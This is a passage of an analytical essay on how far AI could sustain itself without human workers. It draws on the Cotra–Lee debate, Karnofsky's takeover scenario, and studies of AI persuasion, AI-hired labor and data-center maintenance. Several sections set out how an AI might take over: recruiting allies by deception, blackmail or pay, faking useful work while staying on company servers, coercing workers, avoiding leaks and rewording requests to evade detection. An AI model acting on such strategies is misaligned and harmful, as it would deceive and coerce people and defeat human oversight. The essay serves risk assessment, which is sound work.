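Lee expects most physical work to follow this pattern. A humanoid robot usually has to compete with a simpler machine that costs less, lasts longer and can do 90% of the task if a person brings it a box of parts. A factory owner will buy the simpler machine and keep the person. As the machines improve, they may do 95% or 99% of the task, but the owner will still hire someone for the rest and then expand the operation. Economists would call the machine and the worker complements, meaning that each makes the other more valuable.

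Businesses could need human workers for a long time. If machines take over 99% of a job and output then grows a hundredfold, the business employs as many people as it did at the start. It could look almost fully automated and still be unable to run without them.

Lee's argument also explains why the market might never pay to automate the last percent of work. Developing a machine for a task costs about the same whether the task employs a thousand people or ten. Once specialized machines do most of the work, many odd jobs remain, in different places and needing different skills. Each has a small wage bill, so automating it would save very little. Lee's examples include jobs in crawl spaces, on telephone poles and in a particular mine in Chile.

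I find this convincing for machines that do one thing, but weaker for a robot that can do many, because its makers could spread the cost of development over all the odd jobs, which together would be an enormous market. The remaining work also becomes more valuable as everything around it is automated, since one absent worker can then leave a hundred machines idle. Cotra is counting on these many-purpose robots. Lee doesn't say they are impossible, and he thinks the machines' share might reach 100% after a decade or so if companies could drop humanoid robots into more and more of the workforce.

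Lee therefore plans to judge his view by how many humanoid robots factories make. He will take a sharp rise as a sign that he was wrong, even if the robots aren't very good, but if robotics advances quickly and factories still make few humanoids, he will take that as a sign that people still have an essential role. He said cheap, reliable robots with clumsy hands could do most tasks if people redesigned the world's machines to have bigger knobs. Cotra agrees that humanoids matter, but she would also count specialized machines taking over more of the stack as evidence for her side.

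An AI that wanted to survive without people would also pay for automation that a business would not. A factory owner has no reason to spend a million dollars to replace one low-paid worker, but such an AI would have a very good reason, and if it already controlled a lot of money or industry, it could automate the remaining work at a loss. So the complementarity argument makes self-sufficiency less likely to arise as a by-product of ordinary commerce, but does little to rule it out as a deliberate project.

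### A chip industry without its staff

Lee also worries that machines would lack some of what workers know. He asked Cotra to imagine that everyone who works in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving the machines and the textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity could well take decades to restart the factories. Thousands of people in Taiwan each know something very specific, such as the settings that keep one machine from having a certain problem. This is *tacit knowledge*, skill that workers have but have not written down, and Lee thinks the rest of the economy is full of it.

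Nobody has run the experiment, so "decades" is a guess. The survivors would also differ from an AI in important ways. They would have hands and could improvise in a workshop, but they couldn't make ten thousand copies of their best engineer.

The first of Cotra's two replies was that AI systems would already have the knowledge. Automating the Taiwanese worker's job is profitable, so companies would have trained AI on it through reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and gets rewarded for good results.

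For this to work, chipmakers would have to let an AI practice on very expensive equipment, or learn from the experts as they worked, for long enough to see the rare faults. A problem that comes up every five years may not come up during a year of training. Companies would have to do the same at their suppliers, where there is less money in automation. The knowledge would also have to reach the AI that needed it, but chipmakers guard their methods, and an AI trained inside one company might be of no use to an AI somewhere else. Lee allowed that some AI might one day hold all the information the others needed, but he thought it was an open question how much information AIs would have.

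Cotra's second reply was that AI might become so good at learning that it wouldn't need the training. It would read the textbooks for an unfamiliar job, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. This reply is stronger than the first because it would also cover the obscure suppliers, but it assumes more about future AI.

An AI without human supporters would have to learn to make chips while its own chips and robots were failing, and it would have to succeed before it had too few left. A larger stock of spare chips would give it more time to learn. However hard it thought, it would still need test runs, and a bad enough mistake could ruin a machine that it didn't yet know how to replace.

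The replies work better in combination. If training had covered the common and valuable jobs, the AI would have to learn only the rest by trial and error. Lee's scenario is also harsher than necessary, since the experts vanish without warning. An AI that was in no hurry could keep them around until it had learned what they knew.

The closest thing to a real test is TSMC's attempt to make advanced chips in Arizona. Collier, the moderator, said that whenever people discuss bringing chip production back to the United States, they say the country has too few workers and that those workers lack the right training. Lee, who said he didn't know enough about the industry to have a strong view, suggested two explanations. One is that factories need someone on the night shift in case a machine breaks, and Taiwanese workers may be more willing to do that than Americans. The other is that the workers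 need very specific knowledge that is hard to get in America.

A robot that could follow instructions would be a good solution to the shortage of people willing to work nights, but only if someone could tell it what to do.

TSMC's experience in Arizona can't settle this by itself. It is an easier case than Lee's thought experiment, because TSMC can fly in experts from Taiwan. Successful production there would show that experts can teach newcomers, but not that newcomers could have managed with textbooks alone. If production goes badly, the cause might be permits, construction or hiring. It would be more useful to know how often the engineers in Arizona have to ask Taiwan for help, and how many of their questions are answered in the manual.

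### Slow diffusion

Lee reasons from cases, while Arvind Narayanan and the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor make a more general argument for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). According to a course page from Aalborg University, they expect AI's effects to unfold over decades. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so the label doesn't imply that AI is unimportant.

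Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish invention, innovation and diffusion, which people tend to lump together as "progress in AI". A reviewer in Jotwell, a journal in which legal scholars recommend each other's work, explains the terms with an example from law. Making a better language model is invention, turning it into a better tool for legal research is innovation, and getting law firms to use the tool widely is diffusion. According to the reviewer, Narayanan and Kapoor think that generative AI has so far produced mostly invention.

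In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan adds that there is a big gap between models and products, and that we can't tell from evaluating a model whether the product will be useful. In February 2026 he and Kapoor used their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, to present a paper on measuring the gap between what AI agents can do and what they do reliably. Lee made much the same point about Waymo's 99%.

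Some critics object mainly to the word "normal". *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that a change can be gradual and still differ completely in kind from earlier ones. That may be true, but it doesn't dispute the slow timetable, so it doesn't help us judge whether self-sufficient AI is ten years away or fifty.

Cotra expects the AI industry to adopt new AI quickly, which addresses the timetable. Self-sufficiency also doesn't require AI to spread to every industry. An AI could run its own mines and chip factories even if law firms, schools and hospitals went on as they are for a century.

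I think this is a good reply to an argument from regulation, and so to part of the Waymo case. Waymo's cars have to deal with school buses and with a motor vehicle department that can order them off the freeway, and a chip factory doesn't. The reply is weaker in the Starship case, because Lee suspected that the problems there were maintenance, reliability and thin margins, which would remain even if the owner were enthusiastic.

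People who expect slow automation can also argue that an AI's self-sufficiency depends on when the last essential link in the production chain is automated, while most discussion of how automation spreads is about the average firm. Suppose the chain had 100 essential links, each with a 95% chance of being fully automated within ten years. If those chances were independent, the probability that all 100 would be automated in that time would be about 0.6%. If a single breakthrough would automate either all of them or none, the probability would be 95%.

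The number of links is unknown, and an AI could get around some of the missing ones with substitutes or stockpiles. Still, I suspect much of the difference between Cotra's ten years and Lee's fifty comes from their expectations about the odd jobs. Cotra expects general-purpose robots and fast learning to solve most of them at about the same time. Lee has watched engineers spend years on one odd job after another, and he expects each of the others to be difficult in its own way.

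## The view that an AI would need some workers but not their support

Cotra and Lee disagree by about 40 years about when machines could do the last odd jobs in the AI production stack. That date matters less if an AI can get people to do whatever it can't do itself. The AI would still depend on human labor, but it wouldn't need supporters, because the workers wouldn't have to approve of it or even know they were working for an AI.

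Cotra thinks an AI could take over before it is self-sufficient, so she wants safety measures in place well before any AI is clearly self-sufficient. She adds that an AI attempting an early takeover would have to make itself more self-sufficient along the way, perhaps in secret, and that people could watch for signs of this.

### A headquarters in someone else's name

Holden Karnofsky made the argument in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog, Cold Takes. He asked readers to suppose that AI systems were working together to overthrow humanity. These systems have no bodies and only roughly human abilities, but they can do anything a person could do remotely from a computer.

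Karnofsky's main point is that there would be many copies of the AI. Training such a system would take far more computation than running it. He assumed about 10^30 operations for training and 10^14 operations per second for each running copy. Dividing the first by the second gives 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years of running time. Whoever trained the system could therefore use the same amount of computation to run several hundred million copies for a year each, equal in number to 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money and rent more computers.

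Karnofsky grants that if the plan became obvious, people could attack or shut down the few places where most of the servers are. The AIs would therefore need property where they could run servers safely, which he calls an "AI headquarters". To get it, they could give human allies valuable inventions or instructions for making a lot of money, and ask them to rent servers and buy buildings. The headquarters would officially belong to people, so the authorities might find it very hard to detect the danger. Even if governments allowed very few AIs to run, a single one that broke into some servers could start this way. From outside, it might look like a few people renting computers to trade stocks.

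Karnofsky's list of ways to recruit allies includes manipulation, deception, blackmail and sincere promises of better treatment once the AIs are in charge. Only people who knowingly accept such a promise would be supporters. A blackmailed official would be helping unwillingly, and a deceived landlord wouldn't know whom they were helping. The AIs might not need allies at first, because they could stay on a company's servers and fake evidence of useful work, and the company's staff would keep the machines running.

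Karnofsky says much less about where the headquarters would get electricity, spare parts and new chips. Presumably the AIs would buy them as any business does, and a technician would fix the cooling system for the usual fee. That seems reasonable in peacetime, but it leaves the AIs dependent on the ordinary economy and everyone who works in it. If they attacked, they could kill or drive away their suppliers. They would have to win quickly, live off stockpiles or leave most of the economy intact.

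### Workers with earpieces

An AI that already controlled an economy could organize the remaining workers more directly through *AI-directed labor*, in which people do physical work on an AI's step-by-step instructions. In Cotra's version, unskilled workers wear head-mounted cameras and earpieces. The AI sees a broken machine through the camera, tells the worker which panel to open, and watches the repair.

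This would get around part of Lee's worry about tacit knowledge, because the AI would need to know how the machine works but wouldn't need hands. It would help less with mostly manual skills such as welding, because someone can't become a good welder just by listening to one.

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, treats AI-directed labor as the first stage of very fast industrial growth, before fully automated robot factories. Workers would wear sensors, perhaps just a phone, and AI would use the data to advise each of them, improve whole factories and coordinate large projects. This stage requires better AI but not better robots, so it could come first. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that it could raise physical output about tenfold, from three sources:

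- Better workers would account for a factor of about 2. The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average, and AI could bring most people up to that level or beyond it.
- Better-run firms would account for a factor of about 3, which is roughly how far top firms are ahead of the average.
- More manual workers would account for another factor of 2, as people left mental jobs that AI had taken over.

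Multiplying these gives 12, which they round down to 10. The last factor looks too high for the world as a whole, where manual workers already far outnumber office workers. The first two may also overlap, since top firms probably owe some of their output to hiring good people.

David Manheim, an AI risk researcher, objected to the first factor. Davidson and Hadshar had assumed that workers' output follows a bell curve, with nobody very far above average. If the real distribution has a fat tail, a few workers are many times better than the rest, and raising everyone to their level would produce far more than a doubling. Benjamin Todd replied that the studies he had seen usually found a bell curve, except in fairly elite knowledge work. But Manheim had already noted that most such studies measure work that doesn't allow for fat tails.

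Todd is probably right about carrying boxes, because nobody can carry 20 times as many as a colleague. Repair may be different, because a great technician might find in ten minutes a fault that others would never find. But much of that advantage is knowledge, which the AI could supply through the earpiece.

An AI that wanted to need fewer people would care about output per worker, so the estimate's factor for extra workers does not apply. The other two factors together give a sixfold gain. If the estimate is right, a sixth of the workforce could produce the same output without any additional robots.

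### Thousands or millions

Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to sustain them, though she would like someone to map the production stack and count. A simple formula gives a rough idea of how fast that number could fall:

people needed = total labor × (1 − automated share)

Total labor is the number of people the stack would need without further automation, and the automated share is the fraction of their work that machines take over. Suppose today's total is 30 million.

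| Automated share | People needed, today's stack | People needed, stack ten times larger |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30 million | 300 million |
| 99% | 300,000 | 3 million |
| 99.9% | 30,000 | 300,000 |
| 99.99% | 3,000 | 30,000 |

Growth can cancel out the labor saved by automation, as with Lee's factory owner. If the stack grew tenfold while the automated share rose from 99% to 99.9%, it would still need 300,000 people.

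In her debate with Lee, Cotra said it matters a lot whether an AI needs a million people or a thousand. If it needs only thousands or hundreds, a takeover might require only a small number of people whom the AI had coerced or who had willingly switched sides. Three thousand people would fit in one company town, where an AI could pay them extremely well or keep them under guard, but it is hard to see how it could secretly coerce 30 million people spread over dozens of countries.

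Lee doubted that the number could get that low. If an AI needed only a thousand workers, he said, it could use humanoid robots instead, even if they broke down every week and had to be repaired or replaced. Cotra explained that she meant a few thousand people working alongside millions of robots. Lee still disagreed, because the remaining jobs would be scattered around the world and the AI couldn't gather the workers in one area. If it needed something from a mine in Chile, someone would have to be at that mine. He didn't know whether the AI would need millions, tens of millions or hundreds of millions of workers.

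The formula leaves out this problem because it ignores where labor is needed. Suppose the stack had 100,000 mines, power plants, substations and warehouses, and each needed one person on hand at all times. Covering one post around the clock takes four or five people on ordinary shifts. Even if machines did 99.99% of the work, the stack would need at least 400,000 people, most of them on standby in case something broke.

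An AI could reduce this number with traveling repair crews, stockpiles and fewer, larger sites. It also wouldn't need everything a modern civilization makes, which is what Lee seemed to be counting. On the other hand, the workers would need food, housing and medical care, which other people or robots would have to provide. Lee's millions seem too high for an AI that only wants to sustain itself, but reaching Cotra's thousands would require a far more compact stack and very good robots.

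### Talking people into it

If an AI needed thousands of people, it would have to find them and get them to act. The best evidence on whether AI can persuade people comes from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford and other universities. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations.

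In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The conversations in the first experiment lasted a median of 14 minutes. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. Relative to that group, AI moved people's views by about 14 points in the first two experiments. Ordinary people moved them by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, and the best performers from a persuasion tournament by 7.2. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved them by 8.3, although they had chosen the topics and spent about eight paid hours preparing.

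The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practice against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The debaters rose to 9.7 points, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. An AI talking through an earpiece might lose much of its advantage, because people can't listen as fast as they can skim. But it would still be about as persuasive as a world-class debater, and it could talk to a million people at once.

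The fourth experiment tested whether people would act after a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 professional canvassers. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence over the comparison group, and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

This is very different from recruiting someone to help an AI against humanity. The participants had volunteered for paid studies, and giving 20 pence to a famous charity is easy and respectable. The effects also faded. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

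Persuasion that fades might still be enough if the AI needed someone to sign a lease once. If it needed lasting loyalty, it could keep talking to the person, as long as they kept answering. Average effects are also a poor guide to how unusual people would respond. An AI looking for a hundred allies could approach millions of people and concentrate on the few who were most receptive.

Persuading workers by deception might be easier. Participants who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had lied or made things up (correlation 0.05). An AI that told a worker a false story about a job might face little suspicion, at least in a short text conversation.

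### Paying for errands

An AI may not have to persuade people to help it if it can pay them. In February 2026 the software engineer Alexander Liteplo launched RentAHuman, a website where AI agents can hire people for errands. An agent can search the profiles, post a task and release payment without a person carrying out any of these steps. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* said the site was probably a gimmick. One AI account was offering $100 to anyone who would hold up a sign in public saying that an AI had paid them to do so, though another task was to collect a registered package from a post office.

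Far more people wanted work on RentAHuman than there were AI agents offering it. Early on, the site displayed more than 160,000 registered people and 81 agents posting jobs, according to Financial Express' *Beyond the bot*. RentAHuman has since claimed more than 787,000 profiles, but a profile only shows that someone signed up.

Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected the 303 tasks publicly visible on February 20. Posters had submitted 99 of them through software channels rather than the website. People can use those channels too, so this doesn't prove that an AI acted on its own. *Rent a human*, from heise online, reported that humans write some of the requests.

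Some task postings do look automated. One account posted 20 tasks, typically less than half a minute apart. Another requested delivery of an item to a particular person in Barcelona at an exact time. A third offered $90 for a robot shell design, explained "I need a body", and got 31 applications.

The median pay was $25 per worker. The 303 tasks had room for 12,049 workers, and Mehta and Deshkumar give two totals for applications, about 30,000 and about 51,000. But fewer than 3% of the places had been filled. One of the researchers applied for a task to follow an Instagram page, followed it, sent proof and never heard back. So the site is decent evidence that many people will offer to work for an unknown employer, but weak evidence that AI agents can get much done this way.

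Workers also couldn't tell whether a person or an AI was hiring them. The site's data labeled 300 of the 303 posters as human, including all 99 that had used software channels. This matters more for the argument than the number of errands, because a worker who thinks the employer is a person has no reason to refuse on the grounds that it's an AI.

Running a chip factory takes workers with particular skills who come back every day. An AI would probably hire them through an ordinary company, as Karnofsky imagines. No experiment has tested whether it could do that for long without anyone finding out.

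### Strikes, leaks and suspicion

The people an AI needed could notice that something was wrong, tell others or stop working. Lee said he didn't think people would put up with wearing earpieces and doing exactly what an AI told them, and that he hoped they wouldn't.

A strike could be very damaging if a few workers kept thousands of machines going. But the workers would have to organize while the AI watched and listened through their equipment. If the AI supplied the expertise through an earpiece, it could also replace a striker with almost anyone willing to wear one. A strike would work best if the strikers had rare manual skills or if nearly everyone refused to replace them.

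Coerced workers might also do bad work on purpose, which would fit Mao's low opinion of forced help. An AI could spot a loose bolt with cameras, but it would have more trouble detecting that a worker had felt a bearing wearing out and pretended not to.

Leaks are a bigger problem for a plan that relies on supporters. Suppose each person who knows the secret independently has a 0.1% chance of exposing it in a given year. With 100 people, the chance that someone exposes it within the year is about 10%. With 1,000 it is 63%, and with 10,000 it is almost certain. An AI would therefore have good reason to tell hardly anyone and to deceive or pay the rest, who would have no secret to reveal. Secrecy might eventually stop mattering. Karnofsky thinks that once a headquarters had enough weapons and human allies, governments might hesitate to attack it even if they knew it was doing unethical things.

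Outsiders might still notice odd leases, payments or job postings. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple rules for spotting abusive tasks on RentAHuman, such as flagging tasks that involve creating accounts or contact outside the site. The rules flagged 52 of the 303 tasks, and the researchers judged all but one of these abusive. They wrote the rules after labeling the same tasks, so the rules would probably do worse on new ones. A careful AI could also reword its requests to avoid being flagged.

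People who became suspicious would also have to act in time. Karnofsky expects some warning signs before an AI takeover, but compares them with those before a civil war or revolution. People may see trouble coming, but the fighting can still start quickly once the rebels think they have a chance of winning.

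## How much of the work behind AI is still done by people

Cotra would like to see a count of the workers in the AI production stack, but nobody seems to have finished one. Official figures cover whole industries, and most of what a mine or a power company produces goes to customers who have nothing to do with AI, so the figures overstate how much labor AI uses today. They may be closer to what an AI would need on its own, because a grid that served only data centers would still need people to repair it.

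### Data centers

Data centers employ few people for their size. When Meta announced its largest site, the Louisiana campus now called Hyperion, in December 2024, it expected 5,000 construction workers at the peak and about 500 permanent jobs. Even so, the Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers and advises their operators, forecast in 2021 that the industry would need about 2.3 million people worldwide by 2025, including technicians, designers and managers.

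Software already does most of the monitoring. It detects failing parts, moves work to other machines and adjusts the cooling. Repair is still mostly manual, as Hong, Sarantopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Self-maintaining [networked] systems*, explained from their experience at Microsoft. The software files a ticket describing the fault and its location, and a skilled technician goes to fix it. Urgent repairs take hours, and the others usually take days.

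When a network link keeps losing data, a technician first pulls out the transceiver, a small plug-in device that converts electrical signals to light, waits a few seconds and pushes it back in. This works surprisingly often, because it restarts the device and can improve the electrical contact. If the link fails again, the technician cleans the transceiver and the end of the optical cable. One cable may contain eight or more fibers, and each has to pass inspection. If cleaning doesn't work, the technician replaces the transceiver and then the cable, which usually means laying new fiber beside and above the racks. If the link still fails, the technician replaces the network card or the switch.

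Microsoft's prototype robots could do the early steps. One pushed its gripper between cables, moved them gently apart and pulled out a transceiver. Another cleaned and inspected the fibers. It could check eight in under 30 seconds, faster than a well-trained person, and it requested human help when it couldn't confirm that a part was clean. Hong and colleagues left laying new fiber for later.

They also adapted the levels that engineers use for self-driving cars to data center maintenance. At level 0, technicians do everything by hand. At level 1 they operate automated devices, and at level 2 they supervise robots doing specialized tasks. At level 3 robots do whole tasks with limited supervision, and at level 4 they do every repair without supervision. In 2024 the group was exploring robots between levels 2 and 3 and found even the basic machines for levels 1 and 2 hard to build. It expected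 the later levels to be easier, but thought a fully self-maintaining data center was many years away.

Even level 4 falls somewhat short of what an AI without people would need, because it covers repairs to the data center but not to the robots. Hong and colleagues said they didn't want today's data center technicians to become robot technicians. They preferred many small robots with shared parts to a few humanoids, partly because small ones are easier to fix. They also thought human hands were poorly suited to the job. Racks can be so tall that even skilled people have trouble lifting out heavy equipment, and cables can be so dense that a finger won't fit between them.

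Microsoft's robots have since improved. *CRAFT*, a page about the company's robotics team, describes a demonstration in which robots removed and replaced every connector on a network switch for Nvidia's GB200 system. In another experiment, run in simulation and on real equipment, one arm parted the cables with a tool modeled on chopsticks while a second arm plugged in a transceiver. These are demonstrations, and Microsoft doesn't say how often the robots would need help over a year in a working data center.

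### Meta's trials

Meta has put repair robots in working data centers. WIRED interviewed current and former Meta workers about the trials, and TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026) summarized the findings in August. Meta has been testing two robots made by Watney Robotics at its campus in Altoona, Iowa, since June 2025. Each has two arms for swapping network cables. Meta is also testing a Kinova arm that switches servers off and on, and ABB machines that reseat parts at its Prometheus site in Ohio.

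After more than a year of trials, the cable robots were still slower than technicians and worked under supervision. One Meta worker estimated that a cable robot could take over up to 80% of the workload in some roles if it really worked. Meta hasn't endorsed that estimate or announced a wider rollout, according to tbreak. Even if the estimate is right, the site would still need someone for the other 20%.

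Some of the problems sound trivial. Meta's inventory robots have grayscale cameras, so they can't tell a red warning light from a green one, and they can get stuck on corners and on cables on the floor. People open doors for the robots and guide them between buildings. A better camera or an automatic door would solve several of these problems fairly cheaply, and operators will presumably install them once the robots do enough work to justify the cost.

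Cabling is harder for robots. Meta has acknowledged internally that robots aren't equipped for the dense cabling in Nvidia's GB300 systems, the successor to the GB200. Microsoft's demonstration doesn't necessarily contradict this, since it involved only one switch. Technicians at a large site deal with thousands of cables from different makers, and with anything the previous person left in the way. Helen Oleynikova, who runs a robotics company, told WIRED that the field had produced "a lot of pilots and demos, but no provable working solution".

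In *Industrial Dexterity Benchmark*, He, Laufer and colleagues (2026) built a board that imitates a data center switch. A robot arm had to grasp a plugged-in cable, pull it out, press its end against a cleaning pad and put it back. People first taught the robot each phase of the task by guiding it by remote control about 100 times. The researchers then ran 48 trials with each combination of cameras and other sensors. The best system, which used one camera on the wrist and another watching the scene, grasped and reinserted the cable 76% of the time. With the wrist camera alone, the rate was 36%.

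That was also the easiest version of the task, with every other port on the board empty. The robot had a simple two-finger gripper, which He and colleagues considered too clumsy to work between tightly packed connectors. If failed attempts were harmless and independent, a robot with a 76% success rate would succeed within three tries about 99% of the time. But in a full rack, a failed attempt might pull on a neighboring cable and cause another fault. Data centers aim to be available more than 99.99% of the time, so their owners can't tolerate many such failures.

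### Changing the building to suit the robot

A data center owner can also get rid of the cables. SoftBank, the Japanese telecommunications company, has developed a rack in which a robot installs a server by pushing it into place. According to SoftBank's *Inside Look* (2025), the back of the server presses against a metal bar that supplies power, while an optical connector and a liquid-cooling connector attach automatically. The mounting has some play, so the server will still slide in if the robot is slightly off. The robot finds the right slot with a camera, lasers and printed codes.

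SoftBank planned to test the rack at a new data center in Tomakomai, Hokkaido, and eventually wants sites that run without human intervention. The design replaces a task that requires dexterity with one closer to loading a shelf, which warehouse robots already do well. This is good evidence that automation shouldn't be judged by how well robots handle equipment made for people. But the rack still depends on pumps, pipes and power equipment, and a robot that can swap a whole server can't repair the one it removed.

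A proposal for data centers in orbit takes the same idea further, because a technician can't easily visit one. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) proposes putting computers in cartridges. A machine like a factory tool changer would remove a faulty cartridge, store it, insert a new one and test the electrical and cooling connections. Other robots would carry spares and look for leaks. Two robot arms would be able to reach every critical part, or one arm would be able to move the other if it got stuck, so repairs could continue if one robot broke. Nobody has built this, but the design suggests that a self-maintaining data center could consist mostly of specialized machines.

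Hong and colleagues think robots could also install networks that are too complicated for people to wire by hand. Data centers with these networks would be more efficient but harder for people to take over again. At level 4, engineers would stop leaving room for technicians in the halls.

Data center owners are also starting to use machines as guards. Robot dogs now patrol some sites, stream video and alert the authorities to intruders, but they don't repair equipment. Fortune (2026) reported that Boston Dynamics, which makes such robots, had seen much more interest from data centers over the previous year.

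### A data center with nobody inside

Microsoft has run a small data center without any repairs, because engineers couldn't go inside. In 2018, its Project Natick sank the data center, a sealed container of servers, off Scotland's Orkney Islands. Microsoft raised the container in July 2020 and reported that its servers had failed at one-eighth the rate of a comparison group on land.

TechRadar reported that eight of the 855 servers failed in two years. The trade publication Data Center Dynamics later put the number at six, compared with eight of 135 servers on land, which fits the one-eighth figure better. With so few failures, the exact ratio could easily be due to luck, but the container clearly did well.

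Part of the explanation may be that there were no people inside the container. Microsoft, quoted in Fortune (2020), said that oxygen, humidity, temperature changes, and people who bump into equipment while replacing parts may all damage servers on land. The container held dry nitrogen and sat in cold water. Hong and colleagues later described a similar problem in ordinary data centers, where a technician who moves cables to reach one part can disturb the connections of others. Because people cause some of the faults, an empty data center would need somewhat fewer repairs than a staffed one.

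Natick is decent evidence that servers can run for two years without anyone touching them, but little evidence that they can run for ten. Eight failures among 855 servers in two years is about 0.5% a year, and that rate should rise as fans, capacitors and solder joints wear out. If it stayed constant, more than half the servers would still be running after a century, which nobody expects. Natick also used ordinary servers, powered through a cable from a fully staffed grid.

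### How fast AI chips would fail without repair

AI chips run hotter and fail more often than Natick's servers. The best-known figures come from *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on a language model it trained on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips. The training stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Faulty chips caused 148 of the interruptions, and faults in the chips' attached memory caused 72.

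Counting both kinds, there were 220 faults in about 2,424 chip-years of operation (16,384 chips for 54 days). That is a rate of 9% a year. If the rate stayed constant and nobody repaired anything, the share of chips still working after *t* years would be

share working = e^(−0.09*t*)

This assumes that the software can work around each failed chip and keep using the others. H100s usually come in servers of eight, and if one fault disabled the whole server, the rate would be eight times as high.

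| Years without repair | Working, if each fault disables one chip | Working, if each fault disables a server of eight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 48% |
| 5 | 64% | 3% |
| 10 | 40% | under 0.1% |

Half the chips would be gone after one to eight years. The true rate of permanent loss would probably be lower at first, because restarting a chip clears some of these faults, and higher after several years, as parts wore out.

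Other published failure rates are of the same order. In *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024), Kokolis and colleagues at Meta found about 2.3 failures per thousand server-days in one cluster of Nvidia's older A100 chips and 6.5 in another. The interruptions to Llama 3's training work out to about 3.8, although the two papers counted failures slightly differently. Systems like the GB300 pack many more chips into each rack, so these rates may not apply to them.

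The staff training Llama 3 had to do significant manual work to restart the training only three times in 54 days, because software found the faulty machines and carried on without them. An AI could do the same for as long as it had machines left. If it had robots that could swap servers, it could also use stored spares. If 9% of chips failed each year, a stock half as large as the original set would last five or six years.

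### Power and cooling would fail first

The calculation assumes that electricity and cooling stay on. A chip failure removes one chip or one server among thousands, but all of them depend on a few transformers, pumps and chillers. One of Nvidia's GB200 racks gives off about 120 kilowatts of heat, as much as 80 household space heaters. If its coolant stops flowing, the chips have to shut down within minutes to avoid damage.

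In August 2023, a dip in grid voltage knocked out chillers at a Microsoft data center near Sydney, and several didn't restart by themselves. According to Microsoft's incident report, three people were on site that night, too few to restart the chillers by hand before the halls got too hot. Operators had to shut down servers, and customers lost services for many hours. Microsoft temporarily increased the night team to seven.

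Nothing had broken permanently, and a better control system could have restarted the chillers without anyone on site. Automating that restart is probably much easier than teaching a robot to handle cables. But a burst pipe or a burned-out transformer needs physical work, and a replacement transformer may weigh many tons.

Suppose that, on average, a site has a power or cooling fault every two years that only people can fix. Without people, its chance of still running after five years would be about 8%, even though 64% of its chips would still work by the more hopeful calculation. The fault rate is invented, but power problems cause about half of serious data center outages in the Uptime Institute's surveys. An AI could improve its odds by spreading itself over many sites, provided they didn't all depend on the same grid.

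Backup generators would help only briefly. Many data centers store enough diesel for a day or two, after which somebody has to bring more.

### Power plants and the grid

Machines already handle most of the second-by-second control of a power grid. Control systems raise and lower the output of power plants to match demand, and relays disconnect a damaged line in a fraction of a second. Operators run many hydroelectric dams, wind farms and solar farms remotely, with nobody on site most of the time.

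People inspect boilers and turbines, deliver and handle fuel, clear trees, replace transformers and put lines back up after storms. The American electric power industry employs about 400,000 people, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and China's State Grid alone employs well over a million. Most of State Grid's new robots will inspect equipment and find faults for people to repair.

People also restart the power grid when it collapses. On April 28, 2025, Spain and Portugal lost nearly all their power within seconds. Grid operators brought power plants back one by one and reconnected the regions in stages, and most customers had electricity again by the next morning. Software could do much of this, but if a switch jams or a plant won't start, somebody has to go there.

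The International Energy Agency estimates that data centers used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024. An AI would need more than 1.5% of the world's power workers to supply them from the existing grid, because a transmission line needs about the same amount of repair however many customers it serves. It would do better to abandon most of the grid and build power plants next to its data centers. Solar panels with batteries look like the best choice, since they need no fuel and have few moving parts. The panels last for decades, but the inverters that convert their output to alternating current usually fail sooner, and replacing them requires electronics from the same kinds of factories that the rest of the AI's supply chain depends on.

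### Construction

*Meta's Largest Data Center Project Is Bringing in 72-Ton Robots* (Ticong, 2026) describes ten autonomous construction robots at a Louisiana solar project that will help power Meta's Hyperion data center. Together they drive nearly 1,000 steel piles into the ground each day.

Installing piles for a solar farm is an ideal job for a robot because the farm needs thousands of nearly identical piles in open ground, and engineers know the position of each one in advance. Wiring a switch room or fitting a coolant pipe around a beam that is slightly out of place is much less repetitive. Electricians, pipefitters and crane crews still do this work, and Meta says it needs more of them. The company has started programs to train thousands of electrical, mechanical and plumbing workers each year, according to TechRepublic.

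The American construction industry employs about eight million people, and only a small share of them build anything for AI. Existing data centers would keep running if construction stopped, so an AI that only wanted to survive could do without builders for years. It would need them in order to grow, or to replace its buildings and power plants.

Robots might eventually take over some of the indoor work too. Microsoft Research's *Future AI Infrastructure* says its robots should handle equipment from rack assembly to disposal. That would include fitting out the computer halls but not constructing the building.

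### What lights-out factories do

A "lights-out" factory can run with nobody on the floor, so the owner can switch off the lights. The usual example is Fanuc, a Japanese company whose robots make other robots. *Fade to Black*, a 2003 article in the magazine Business 2.0, reported that Fanuc's robots could build about 50 robots in 24 hours and run unsupervised for up to 30 days at a time.

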